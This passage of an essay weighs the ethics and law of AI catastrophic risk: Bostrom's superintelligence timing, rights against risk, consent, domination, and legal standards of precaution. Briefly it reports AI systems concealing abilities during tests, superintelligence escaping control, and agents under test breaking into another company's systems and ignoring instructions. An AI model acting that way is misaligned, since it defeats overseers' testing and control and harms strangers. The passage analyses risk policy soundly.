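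A treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would be a reason to wait much longer before launching superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to live that long.

Giving priority to the worse off favors an earlier launch in most versions. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them can't wait for a safer one. The exception is the view that a life is complete at about 70 and gains little from further years. On that view the young have the most to lose, so the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem unattractive mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove.

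He says none of this supports a particular policy on its own. The paper leaves out future generations and questions such as whether digital minds matter morally. Nobody controls the launch date, and trying to delay it could push development towards less careful countries or the military, or end in a permanent ban.

### Objections and replies

Readers on the online forum LessWrong objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* excludes future people. One argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the exclusion very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. He quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred million lives, which implies at least 10 million billion future lives.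 If those lives count and are of ordinary length, lowering the risk by 1 in 60,000 is worth more than giving everyone alive today another 1,400 years.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also said that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. This is a fair defence of studying the question. Shulman and Thornley use a similar restriction in their argument for more safety spending.

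However, counting future people doesn't always favour caution. With γ at 2 and AI making consumption infinite, giving the future more weight lowers Jones's cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change the death rate, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate. It rises in the second case because future generations would live longer too, and in his model they have no other way to get those extra years. If a later, safer system could provide the same benefit, concern for them would be a reason to wait. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that once future people are counted, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

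Another objection is that some people may gain while others lose. At a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's formulas give a break-even risk of 80% for someone who expects to live another 8 years and 34% for someone who expects another 60. A launch with a 50% risk would therefore be a good bet for the older person but a bad one for the younger, who can't opt out. Bostrom accepts that such conflicts exist and thinks that giving priority to the worse off generally favours the old. But his calculations assume that everyone would receive the longer life, and he leaves aside whether some countries or companies would gain more than others. If only a tenth of people received it, average remaining life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years. Without discounting, the launch would pass the cost-benefit test at any risk below 77%, even though nine in ten people would face that risk without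 receiving the longer life.

People also care about things that a count of their own years of life leaves out. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, and he suggests in his paper that the two may roughly cancel out. He said the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he had postponed.

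That last reply doesn't work for a cost-benefit analysis, which counts what living people would pay for, because some would pay for humanity to outlive them. The effect on the result depends on how strongly they want this. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as the rest of her own life as it stands. At a 3% discount rate, her break-even risk falls from 44% to 28%, which is still very high. Other commenters doubted that most people care this much and cited falling birth rates. But a person can want few children, or none, and still object strongly to human extinction.

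The surgery comparison is weakest on consent, because a patient decides about her own operation, whereas whoever decides on a launch decides for everyone. Häggström thinks requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, which he considers too strict, but he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He calls Bostrom's silence on the subject shockingly elitist. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by saying that analysing a choice can help people make it without settling who ought to decide. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is not fully legitimate. His answer is correct, but his models would give a launch the same score whether most people had voted for it or against it.

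Häggström also objects that the paper's stated limits work as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions policymakers may still act on. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

### When the obligation reverses

An obligation that rests on cost-benefit analysis can reverse when the figures change, even if the change doesn't involve extinction or immortality. In variant B of the safeguard example, the benefits of the safeguard exceed its costs by $3 billion. Suppose that installing it would also delay the system by six months, and that doctors could have used the system to save 400 lives in that time. At a VSL of $10 million, the delay costs $4 billion, so the safeguard now fails the test by $1 billion and the developer ought to leave it out. The 400 people might include none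 of the 10 million whom an accident would kill.

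## Why would exposing others to AI risk breach a duty?

If a delay would cost 400 lives, a developer that follows the cost-benefit test leaves out the safeguard in variant B and exposes 10 million people to twice the risk they would otherwise face. One of them could object that the developer has no right to endanger her, whatever the total comes to. Her objection rests on an argument with three premises:

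1. People have a right not to be killed or gravely harmed.
2. This right also protects them from serious risks that others impose on them without their consent or an adequate justification.
3. Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, impose such risks.

If all three claims are true, developers owe precaution to the people they endanger. If no precaution would make the risk acceptable, they owe restraint, which can mean delaying a system or not building it. Most of the dispute is over what makes a risk serious and what makes a justification adequate.

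### The right not to be killed

Hardly anyone disputes the right to life. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose it as a constraint on advanced AI systems, partly because practically every country already protects human life to some extent. Human rights law developed mainly to protect citizens from their own governments, so it doesn't automatically bind companies. Bajgar and Horenovsky want to extend human rights law to AI developers, and note that some countries, mainly in Europe, already let people rely on constitutional rights against private parties.

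The moral right needs no such extension, and it covers careless killing as well as murder.

### Almost every act carries some risk

A right not to be killed does not obviously include a right against risk. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick set out the difficulty in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A right against every risk would forbid almost everything, including driving. If only risks above some level violate rights, a theory of rights has to specify the level, and Nozick saw no principled way to do so. A sliding scale, with a lower permitted probability for a worse harm, fits badly with the rest of the theory, because stealing a penny violates the owner's rights even though she barely notices the loss. If a trivial but certain loss violates rights, it is hard to explain why a small chance of death doesn't.

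Nozick also considered letting people take risks if they compensate anyone they hurt. That rule fails when someone dies, since nobody can compensate the dead, and people would live in fear of harms they knew the rule allowed. He concluded that a society may ban activities that are too dangerous, but must compensate people the ban disadvantages, such as someone with epilepsy who is barred from driving. An AI company could hardly claim this compensation, because Nozick meant it for people barred from ordinary activities that matter in most people's lives.

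The same problem arises for AI. Häggström (2025) observes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to do in 1914. He wouldn't object to an AI model whose chance of ending civilisation was 1 in a million trillion trillion. Anyone who objects to frontier AI therefore has to explain which risks are acceptable.

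In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and asks what can override it. He argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair exchange of risks and benefits, meaning an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because drivers endanger one another and each gets the use of a car in return. Unlike in cost-benefit analysis, large benefits to other people can't make up for a bad deal for the person exposed.

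In variant A of the safeguard example, the safeguard costs $20,000 per exposed person and is worth $500 to each. If the people at risk would pay for it through higher prices, they could be better off without it, and leaving it out might pass Hansson's test. If the savings go to the company's shareholders, leaving it out would fail the test.

Whether a risk passes Hansson's test depends largely on what counts as the system. Developers can argue that AI is part of modern technology as a whole, which has made nearly everyone richer and healthier, and by that standard most risks pass. A critic can look at a single release, from which many of the people exposed gain nothing. Hansson's wording doesn't settle which is right, but the developers' reading is too permissive, because it would excuse almost any danger from an industry that has done some good.

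Courts do not use a fixed cut-off. As Bajgar and Horenovsky explain, most human rights are qualified, which means that a court may weigh them against another right or a public interest and let the other prevail. Only a few, such as the right against torture, allow no exceptions. The law also attaches finite penalties to violations, so people can consider a small chance of committing one and still act. This works for car makers and hospitals, whose accidents regularly come before judges, but it is less useful for an accident after which there might be no courts.

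### Risks that come to nothing

Most dangerous acts hurt nobody, and philosophers disagree about whether these acts wrong anyone. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry has argued that a risk is not in itself a harm, because a probability reflects how often people in similar circumstances get hurt, or how much an observer knows. On this view, someone who drinks contaminated water and never falls ill is no worse off than if the water had been clean.

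John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that someone exposed to a risk loses a safe option, even if no harm follows. A man who sets traps in a field takes away his neighbours' safe route across it, even if they all miss the traps. People need safe options to run their own lives, so Oberdiek counts this as a loss of autonomy. The comparison suits an AI catastrophe less well than a danger people could otherwise have walked around, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of death leaves a woman with the same jobs, friends and places to live as before. Oberdiek could answer that each of these options is now slightly less safe and that she has no safer one to choose instead.

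The argument against AI developers can succeed even if Perry is right about harm. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in a paper defining ethical risk in AI, distinguish wrongs from harms. Someone who drives recklessly and hits nothing may have done wrong without harming anyone. A duty of precaution applies when people act, before anyone knows the outcome.

The first test of a nuclear bomb, in July 1945, is a good example. Three physicists had studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". Scientists now know that it couldn't have happened, so in one sense nobody was ever in danger, but the people who went ahead with the test didn't know that. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI judged that the model probably couldn't yet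 replicate itself and gather resources, and added that the risks needed more research. OpenAI released it anyway. If either decision was wrong, the reason lies in what the decision-makers knew at the time.

The disagreement between Perry and Oberdiek matters more for what people who survive the risk can claim afterwards. If exposure alone is not a loss, a developer that took a terrible risk but happened to cause no harm has nothing to compensate them for.

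### Consent

A person can make a risk permissible by agreeing to it. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump the car over an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can refuse, but AI companies have asked few people, if any, outside the industry whether they accept the risk from AI.

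A doctor needs each patient's informed consent. Häggström draws on a 2006 paper by Hansson to explain why this rule doesn't carry over to large engineering projects. Giving everyone affected a veto would stop most such projects. Without one, some people can't opt out, and in Hansson's view "informed consent" is then the wrong term. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, raises the same problem, and Häggström considers it perhaps the closest parallel to advanced AI.

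He therefore asks for democratic consent. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he thinks neither condition holds now. Even if the companies' plans succeed, they are likely to upend the labour market and the rest of society, and he thinks it unjust to do this to people without asking them.

Democratic consent, however, can't replace the kind of consent a patient gives. Only the holder of a claim can waive it, so a woman who votes against frontier AI and loses has not agreed to the risk. The vote can still justify exposing her to it, because she had a say in the decision and the people who outvoted her face the same danger. But this justification applies only to people who can vote. The leading companies are American, and an American election would give no say to someone in Kenya. Häggström also wants binding international agreements,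 which would help, but governments would negotiate them on behalf of many people who have no vote at home either.

### Domination

On another account, exposing others to AI risk is wrong because of who controls the risk. Douglas and colleagues ask who decides on a risk, who benefits from it, and who is exposed to it. When a developer releases a system for profit, it decides and benefits while bystanders bear the risk, so the bystanders depend on its decisions. Following the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm, Douglas and colleagues call this dependence "domination" if the developer also has more power than the bystanders and can impose the risk arbitrarily. Power is arbitrary when no effective rules, known to everyone concerned, limit its use.

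Their example is a driverless taxi service. The company doesn't dominate its passengers, because they have chosen to ride and it is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers haven't chosen this. Traffic law gives them some protection, but their only other recourse is to campaign for a ban. They can object to being dominated even if the taxis turn out to be very safe, and someone exposed to frontier AI could make the same objection without knowing the probability of an accident.

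Douglas and colleagues think that a developer avoids dominating people if it meets its responsibilities to reduce the risk and to answer for its decisions. This standard seems too weak. The idea of domination comes from the republican tradition, in which a slave with a kind master is still dominated because the master could stop being kind. By the same reasoning, a company doesn't limit its own power by behaving well or making promises it can rewrite. That requires an outside constraint, such as a law the company can't change.

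The domination account also leaves out the size of the risk. If a legislature authorised and closely supervised a company's activity that had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the company's power would no longer be arbitrary, but people would still have good reason to object. Imposing a risk can therefore be wrong without domination, so domination is best understood as an additional complaint about AI development.

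### Do developers impose the risk?

Häggström relies partly on AI developers' own statements to answer sceptics who accept the argument so far but deny that developers put anyone in serious danger. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10% to 25%. Estimates like Amodei's cover AI development as a whole, so they don't show how much risk one company or one release adds. But the two statements make it hard for either company to claim it didn't know about the risk.

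Häggström also argues that developers should have to show that a system's risk is small before they release it. He says they can't do this with their present tests. No finite set of tests covers every situation in which people will use a system. A capable system may also conceal its abilities during a test, and testing it already exposes the staff to whatever it can do.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, a UK parliamentary committee has since cited the incident as evidence that AI systems can ignore or override instructions. The incident is good evidence that developers can endanger strangers before they release anything, but much weaker evidence of a risk of mass death.

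Putting the burden of proof on developers is reasonable, since they create the danger and know the most about their systems. But nobody can prove that an unprecedented accident is extremely unlikely, so a strict enough standard of proof would amount to a ban.

A developer might also blame the system itself, or a criminal who misuses it. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't predict what a machine-learning system will do, and that it seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they can't control. But developers do control which precautions they take, and unpredictability is a reason to take them, just as a zoo needs a cage for a tiger because it can't predict what the tiger will do. Responsibility can also be shared, so blaming a criminal user need not clear the company that gave him the tool. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán,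 2024) examines how users and developers share responsibility when an AI agent acts with little supervision.

### The defence that others would build it

Developers can reply that someone else would build the same system if they held back. Häggström lists this among the likely reasons companies continue despite the danger, and illustrates it with Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible".

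The reply matters in cost-benefit analysis, which compares what happens if the developer acts with what happens if it doesn't. Without the safeguard, the system in variant B carries 1,000 expected deaths. Suppose that if the developer holds it back, there is a 90% chance that a rival releases an equally dangerous and equally useful system. Holding back then avoids only 100 expected deaths, but it also gives up only a tenth of the expected benefits, because the rival would probably provide them instead. A release that failed the test before still fails it, by a smaller margin. If the rival is certain to release its system, the developer's choice affects only who makes the profit.

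The defence works better if the rival is more careless than the developer. Suppose the developer would install the safeguard and the rival wouldn't, so that the developer's system would cause 500 expected deaths and the rival's would cause 900. If the developer's release would keep the rival out of the market, it would save 400 lives in expectation, worth $4 billion at a VSL of $10 million. But if the rival is just as likely to release its system either way, the developer's release adds 500 expected deaths to the rival's 900.

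The industry's history suggests that new developers add to the competition more often than they replace existing developers. In Häggström's account, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. All four companies went on to build frontier systems.

On a duty-based view, the defence that someone else would create the danger anyway has less force, because a developer is responsible for the danger it creates itself. In a well-known 1973 example from Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist, can have a job in weapons research, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the post and do more damage. A simple consequentialist would conclude that George should obviously accept. Williams objected that this reasoning ignores each person's special responsibility for his own actions rather than other people's.

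Häggström insists that explaining the companies' behaviour doesn't excuse it. He compares their behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both are worse off if both do it than if neither does. The excuse also justifies too much if everyone can use it. Two drivers who race through a village could each claim that the other would have raced anyway. If that excused them both, the villagers' right would stop protecting them as soon as there was a second reckless driver.

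Duty-based views still have to give some weight to the defence that a developer's release displaces a worse one. If the release lowers the danger to everyone exposed, the developer can justify it to each of them. Even if it doesn't, a threshold deontologist might accept the release if it averted a catastrophe. The developer would need good evidence that its release does displace a worse one. The defence also depends on the developer being more careful than its rivals, so it does little to justify leaving out a safeguard.

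The defence also assumes that rivals won't agree to hold back together. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to develop AI at a "balanced rate", and LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns* reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed him. It is easy to support slowing down in public, so this doesn't show that any of them would stop. But a developer that blames its rivals for its own haste has at least a duty to find out whether they would accept an agreement.

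### The state's duty to protect life

Developers have a duty not to endanger people. A government that builds no AI could fully respect that duty while companies on its territory endangered everyone. Its residents therefore also need a claim to state protection from others, and human rights law recognises one. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights interprets it as requiring governments to act against certain dangers they know or ought to know about.

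*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a rubbish tip beside slum housing in Istanbul. Experts warned in 1991 that methane could explode there. Two years later it did, killing 39 people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives. The European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life. It held that the duty to protect life applies to any public or private activity that may endanger it, and especially to dangerous industries, for which a state must have rules on licensing, operation and supervision.

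The court added that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, and found that a system to extract the gas would not have been excessively expensive. The cost of a precaution therefore limits what a state must do. But the court didn't compare the cost of the system with a monetary value for the residents' lives.

*KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women, concerned climate change, which has many causes and distant effects. The court decided it under Article 8, the right to private and family life. According to Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, the court said that Article 8 includes a right to effective protection from serious adverse effects of climate change on people's lives, health, well-being and quality of life. The court chose not to examine the case under Article 2, the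 right to life. Wadud (2024), in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland*, argues that the case still contributed to the law on that right by taking a liberal approach to foreseeable risk. The court indicated that Article 2 could apply to a threat that is serious, genuine, sufficiently ascertainable and reasonably close in time.

The judgment also bears on the defence that others would build the AI anyway. The court rejected the "drop in the ocean" argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter. Claimants need only show that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that the harm would never have happened if the state had acted. Some causal link is still necessary because, as Stoyanova (2024) explains, a state's duties to act rest on the idea that action would have protected people better. By this reasoning,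 a European government couldn't excuse itself merely because most frontier AI comes from elsewhere, but claimants would have to name a measure that might have helped.

They would face other obstacles too. The climate case rested on a broad scientific consensus, but experts disagree widely about catastrophic risk from AI, so a government could deny that the threat is sufficiently ascertainable. The convention also doesn't bind the United States. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the court refused to let a group of young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions. A European endangered by an American developer could therefore probably bring a complaint only against her own government.

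Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, called the right to life the supreme right and found no in-depth research on how AI affects it. In a 2026 report, the UN human rights office applies states' duties to respect, protect and fulfil human rights to every stage of an AI system's life. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, the office wants states to avoid or prohibit certain systems whose serious risks can't be effectively reduced. The argument about developers also moves from precaution to restraint, but the office's examples are mainly public uses such as policing, border control and the military.

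In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further, recommending that regulators approve high-risk AI systems in advance. It also called for a ban on developing very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, that might escape human control, according to Mondaq's summary, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. British regulators currently have no power to test an AI system before its release or to stop the release, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

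The committee's report focuses on discrimination, privacy and access to a remedy. These are good reasons to regulate the AI that employers and public agencies use, but the right to life would be a more natural basis for banning superintelligence. The government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

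## How much precaution does each approach require?

A state that must protect life, or a developer that must respect it, still needs to know when it has done enough. Legislators and courts settle this with standards of precaution, which set how far someone must reduce a risk before proceeding with an activity. The four standards below come from American and British law, and each is usually stricter than the one before.

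### The Hand formula

The most lenient standard requires a precaution only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Lawyers call this the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in the federal appeals case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (2d Cir. 1947). According to Casebriefs' summary of the case for law students, a barge came loose in January 1944 while a towing company was trying to move it, then drifted off and sank. The barge owner's employee, who was supposed to be watching it, had gone ashore.

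Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless. He reasoned that this depended on the probability P of an accident, the loss L if one happened, and the burden B of preventing it. Someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. When a precaution only lowers the probability of harm, P is the size of the reduction, and the formula becomes the cost-benefit test for a single precaution.

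The formula adds up harm across people, so it is open to the same complaint that the woman in variant A made. Simons (2008), in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis and Tradeoffs*, gives the example of a bus that is full on Monday and carries one passenger on Tuesday. The formula seems to let the driver go faster on Tuesday. Judge Richard Posner has acknowledged that if the loss depends partly on the victims' incomes, drivers may take less care in poor neighbourhoods. Using one VSL for everybody removes the effect of income, but the formula would still seem to let the bus driver go faster on Tuesday.

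### Gross disproportion

British safety law often requires employers to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable. The leading case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner had died when an unsupported section of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith compared the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, as Hand had done, but he weighted the comparison towards safety. An employer may refuse a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. As a formula, the employer may refuse if

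cost > d × benefit,

where d is a disproportion factor greater than 1.

The court gave no figure for d. At the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for high ones. American negligence law contains traces of the same idea. In *Between absolutism and efficiency*, Keating (2019) reads one well-known opinion about uninsulated trolley wires as excusing a company because insulation would have been disproportionately expensive for the safety it added.

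The British rule also puts the burden of proof on the employer, so if neither side can establish how large the risk is, the employer has to take the precaution. This could matter more than the size of d for a new kind of AI system, because the probability of an accident is the most uncertain figure.

### Feasible precaution

Some American statutes require companies to reduce a serious risk as far as is "feasible", a word that also appears in the European Union's AI Act. The main example is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. In *American Textile Manufacturers v. Donovan* (1981), cotton manufacturers argued that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) should have weighed costs against benefits before limiting cotton dust, which causes lung disease. The Supreme Court disagreed, reading "feasible" as "capable of being done" (Driesen 2011). It held that Congress had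 already put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it impossible.

Keating's *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018) divides feasibility into a technological question and an economic one. The technological question is how far a determined industry could reduce the risk, which may be further than anyone has yet managed. One court upheld a coke-oven emissions limit that the most modern plant in operation met only a third of the time. By analogy, a regulator could require an AI safeguard that nobody had finished building, if the regulator had good evidence that developers could build it by the deadline.

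A rule is economically feasible if the industry as a whole can bear the cost and remain profitable and competitive. Individual companies may fail, particularly those that have lagged behind their rivals on safety. OSHA generally assumes that an industry can cope if compliance takes less than 1% of its revenue. In one case the cost was also below 10% of profits, and OSHA saw no threat to the industry. OSHA concluded that a proposed limit on a toxic substance was not feasible for electroplaters because it would have cost them 2.7% of revenue but 65% of profits, which might have made electroplating unprofitable.

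### No significant risk

The strictest standard requires an activity to be safe, whatever that costs. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 allows pesticide residue on food only if there is "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", with an extra margin of safety for infants and children. Part of the Clean Air Act aims to keep the lifetime cancer risk of the person most exposed to a pollutant below one in a million. Regulators can apply this standard even when they can't estimate the risk. In a case about toxic water pollution, a court told the Environmental Protection Agency to guard against "incompletely understood dangers" as well as familiar ones.

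Keating finds the same standard in some product liability cases. A hospital worker in Wisconsin wore up to 40 pairs of latex gloves a shift and developed a severe allergy and asthma. Doctors did not yet know that latex allergy existed, so the manufacturer could hardly have discovered the danger at a reasonable cost. The court still held the gloves defective because wearers reasonably expect protective gloves not to injure them. A similar rule for AI would make developers liable for dangers that no test available at the time could have detected.

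An activity can be safe without being free of all risk. In a 1980 case about benzene, Justice Stevens held that OSHA must find a "significant" risk before it regulates, and pointed out that few people call driving or breathing city air unsafe. He suggested that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, while a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. The feasibility standard also requires a significant risk, so a company doesn't have to buy every safety measure it can afford.

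### The safeguard under each standard

The $2 billion safeguard avoids five expected deaths in variant A of the example, a benefit valued at $50 million, and 500 in variant B, a benefit valued at $5 billion.

| Standard | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | Not required, since the cost is 40 times the benefit | Required |
| Gross disproportion | Required only if the factor is at least 40 | Required |
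| Feasible precaution | Required if the risk is significant and the industry can afford it | Same as variant A |
| No significant risk | Depends on how the regulator measures the risk | Same as variant A |

A factor of 40 is well above anything the Health and Safety Executive suggested, so a British court that accepted the probability would probably let the developer leave out the safeguard in variant A. But a factor of 10 makes a large difference if the probability is wrong. The Hand formula requires the safeguard once the initial chance of an accident exceeds 1 in 250, and a factor of 10 lowers that threshold to 1 in 2,500.

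Whether the safeguard is economically feasible depends on the size of the industry. If developers paid the $2 billion in one year, the cost would fall below OSHA's guideline of 1% of revenue only if the industry's revenue exceeded $200 billion. A smaller industry might still be able to afford it, but OSHA would look more closely at profits and prices. A developer would have to give up the release if it couldn't pay but its rivals could.

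Before considering cost, a regulator has to decide whether the risk is significant, and variant A can look trivial or intolerable depending on the measure. If the 100,000 victims could be anyone on Earth, each of the 8 billion people alive has a 1 in 800 million chance of dying, about the same as the risk from a drink of water in Stevens's example. A regulator who looks only at individual risk would require no precautions. If the accident would instead kill everyone in a particular city of 100,000, each resident faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, a hundred times the Clean Air Act's limit. The safeguard would lower this only to 1 in 20,000, so a regulator using that limit would forbid the release even with the safeguard.

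Individual risk is a poor measure for a catastrophe whose victims could be anyone. Even in variant B, with 10 million deaths, each person's risk would be only 1 in 8 million. The accident would have to kill 80 million people before the average person's risk reached one in a million. A regulator who finds this result unacceptable has to consider total deaths as well, which means adding up harm across people. Regulators also have reason to look beyond a single release, because the one in a million limit covers a lifetime, and a person who lives through 800 releases as dangerous as variant A would reach it.

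### Keating's case for putting harm first

The feasible and safe-level standards can both require a company to spend more on preventing harm than the harm would cost. Keating admits that the economic objection to this is "a knockdown argument" on its own terms, because spending more than a benefit is worth leaves people worse off overall. But he rejects its assumption that every cost and benefit can be exchanged at some price. His view has support in American law. He cites a count of ten major regulatory statutes from the 1960s to the 1980s, of which only two expressly authorised agencies to balance benefits against costs in their core decisions.

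Keating argues that serious harm, such as blindness or the loss of a leg, takes away abilities that people need for almost any life they might choose. Most benefits are worth having only to people with particular aims. Exceptional hand-eye coordination, for example, is essential to a tennis champion but nearly useless to a law professor. He thinks this difference explains why a stranger may break a drowning woman's arm to pull her out of the water, but may not, without her consent, break it to inject a serum that would make her as clever as David Hume.

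The argument also depends on who gains and who loses. A person who buys a car without an optional safety feature saves her own money and takes the risk herself. When a company saves money by endangering strangers, no single person has made that exchange. Keating borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which fallen equipment has trapped a television technician. He is in agony and might die, and his colleagues can free him only by interrupting a match that millions of people are watching. If enough viewers would pay a little to keep watching, a cost-benefit analysis could favour leaving him there. Keating thinks that the viewers' disappointment, however many of them there are, is not comparable to the technician's suffering.

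Safety can still give way to something of similar importance. Keating would relax a limit on pesticides if it reduced harvests so much that people went hungry. By the same reasoning, a developer could object to a safeguard because the delay would lead to the deaths of 400 patients, but not because it would reduce sales.

High-speed driving is a difficult case for this argument. As Simons reports, the philosopher Alastair Norcross points out that lower speed limits would prevent many deaths, yet most people accept the present limits for convenience. Keating would put driving, if it counts as a single activity, under the feasibility standard, because nobody knows how to make it safe and society can't give it up. But driving would survive a limit of 50 miles an hour, so the standard seems to require one. Keating could say that the extra risk on any one journey is insignificant, but a developer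 could say the same about variant A when the victims could be anyone on Earth. His priority for avoiding harm is more convincing when identifiable groups, such as the residents of one city, face a substantial risk.

Another objection is that $2 billion could save 200 lives elsewhere, at $10 million each, instead of five. Keating replies that standards of precaution describe what particular people owe to those they endanger. The glove manufacturer couldn't have answered the injured hospital worker by donating to cancer research, even if the donation would have saved more lives. This is a good answer to a developer that wants to skip the safeguard, since it would probably keep the savings rather than spend them on hospitals. The reply is weaker when a government with a fixed budget has to choose between two safety programmes, because it owes protection to the people each programme covers.

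### The dispute over feasibility

In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) studied one regulation from OSHA and one from the Environmental Protection Agency. They concluded that feasibility analysis produces both too much and too little regulation, and that it has no normative justification. In a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about the paper, also titled *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Eric Posner calls the method "conceptually confused".

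For example, under this rule a very profitable industry may have to spend $2 billion to avoid $50 million of expected harm, while an industry that barely breaks even can leave a much greater danger in place because removing it would put every company out of business. Concern for welfare can't explain this, since the rule ignores the size of the benefit once the risk is significant. Rights don't seem to explain it either, because a worker's claim to a safe workplace shouldn't depend on her industry's profit margin.

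Keating replies that the feasibility standard is a fallback. Ideally every activity would be safe, and regulators should turn to feasibility only when an activity can't be made safe and people can't do without it, as Congress assumed about milling cotton and refining petroleum. Closing such an industry would do more harm, even to its workers, than tolerating some of its risks. Closure therefore matters because of what society would lose, and companies' profits matter only as evidence of how close the industry is to closing.

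That answers the charge of incoherence, but it limits where the standard can apply. Keating leaves it to be argued case by case whether an activity is important enough. A developer could make a reasonable case that AI as a whole is now as important as cotton milling was. It would have more trouble arguing that society can't do without one particular release, or can't wait a year for a safer version. Without such an argument, Keating's reasoning implies that the release must meet the stricter requirement of posing no significant risk.

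Driesen responds to Masur and Posner with a defence based on welfare. One argument of this kind is that higher prices harm each customer slightly, whereas an injury or a lost job harms one person severely. A rule that requires more spending on safety until many jobs are at stake would then avoid the heaviest individual losses. But this argument only justifies giving extra weight to heavy losses, which a cost-benefit analysis could also do.

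The complaint that the feasibility standard regulates too little is harder to answer, and Keating concedes part of it in a footnote. If an activity isn't worth its risks, the standard can protect people less than cost-benefit analysis does. Suppose an AI system would bring $3 billion in benefits and $5 billion in expected harm, and nobody could make it safer without making it useless. A cost-benefit analyst would oppose the release. A regulator applying the feasibility standard would have to allow it if they treated releasing such systems as the activity to be preserved.

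### Thresholds as a formula

Threshold deontologists allow a duty to give way when enough is at stake, and critics often complain that they never say how much is enough. The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina tried to make the idea precise in their 2010 book *Law, Economics, and Morality*, which builds moral constraints into economic analysis. In simplified notation, let H be the harm that an act imposes and B the benefit it brings. An additive threshold permits the act only if

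B > H + K,

where K is a fixed amount by which the benefit must exceed the harm. A multiplier threshold permits it only if

B > m × H,

where m is greater than 1. Setting K to 0 or m to 1 gives the ordinary cost-benefit test.

Leaving out the safeguard in variant A saves $2 billion and imposes $50 million of expected harm. The additive version forbids this if K is at least $1.95 billion, and the multiplier version forbids it if m is at least 40.

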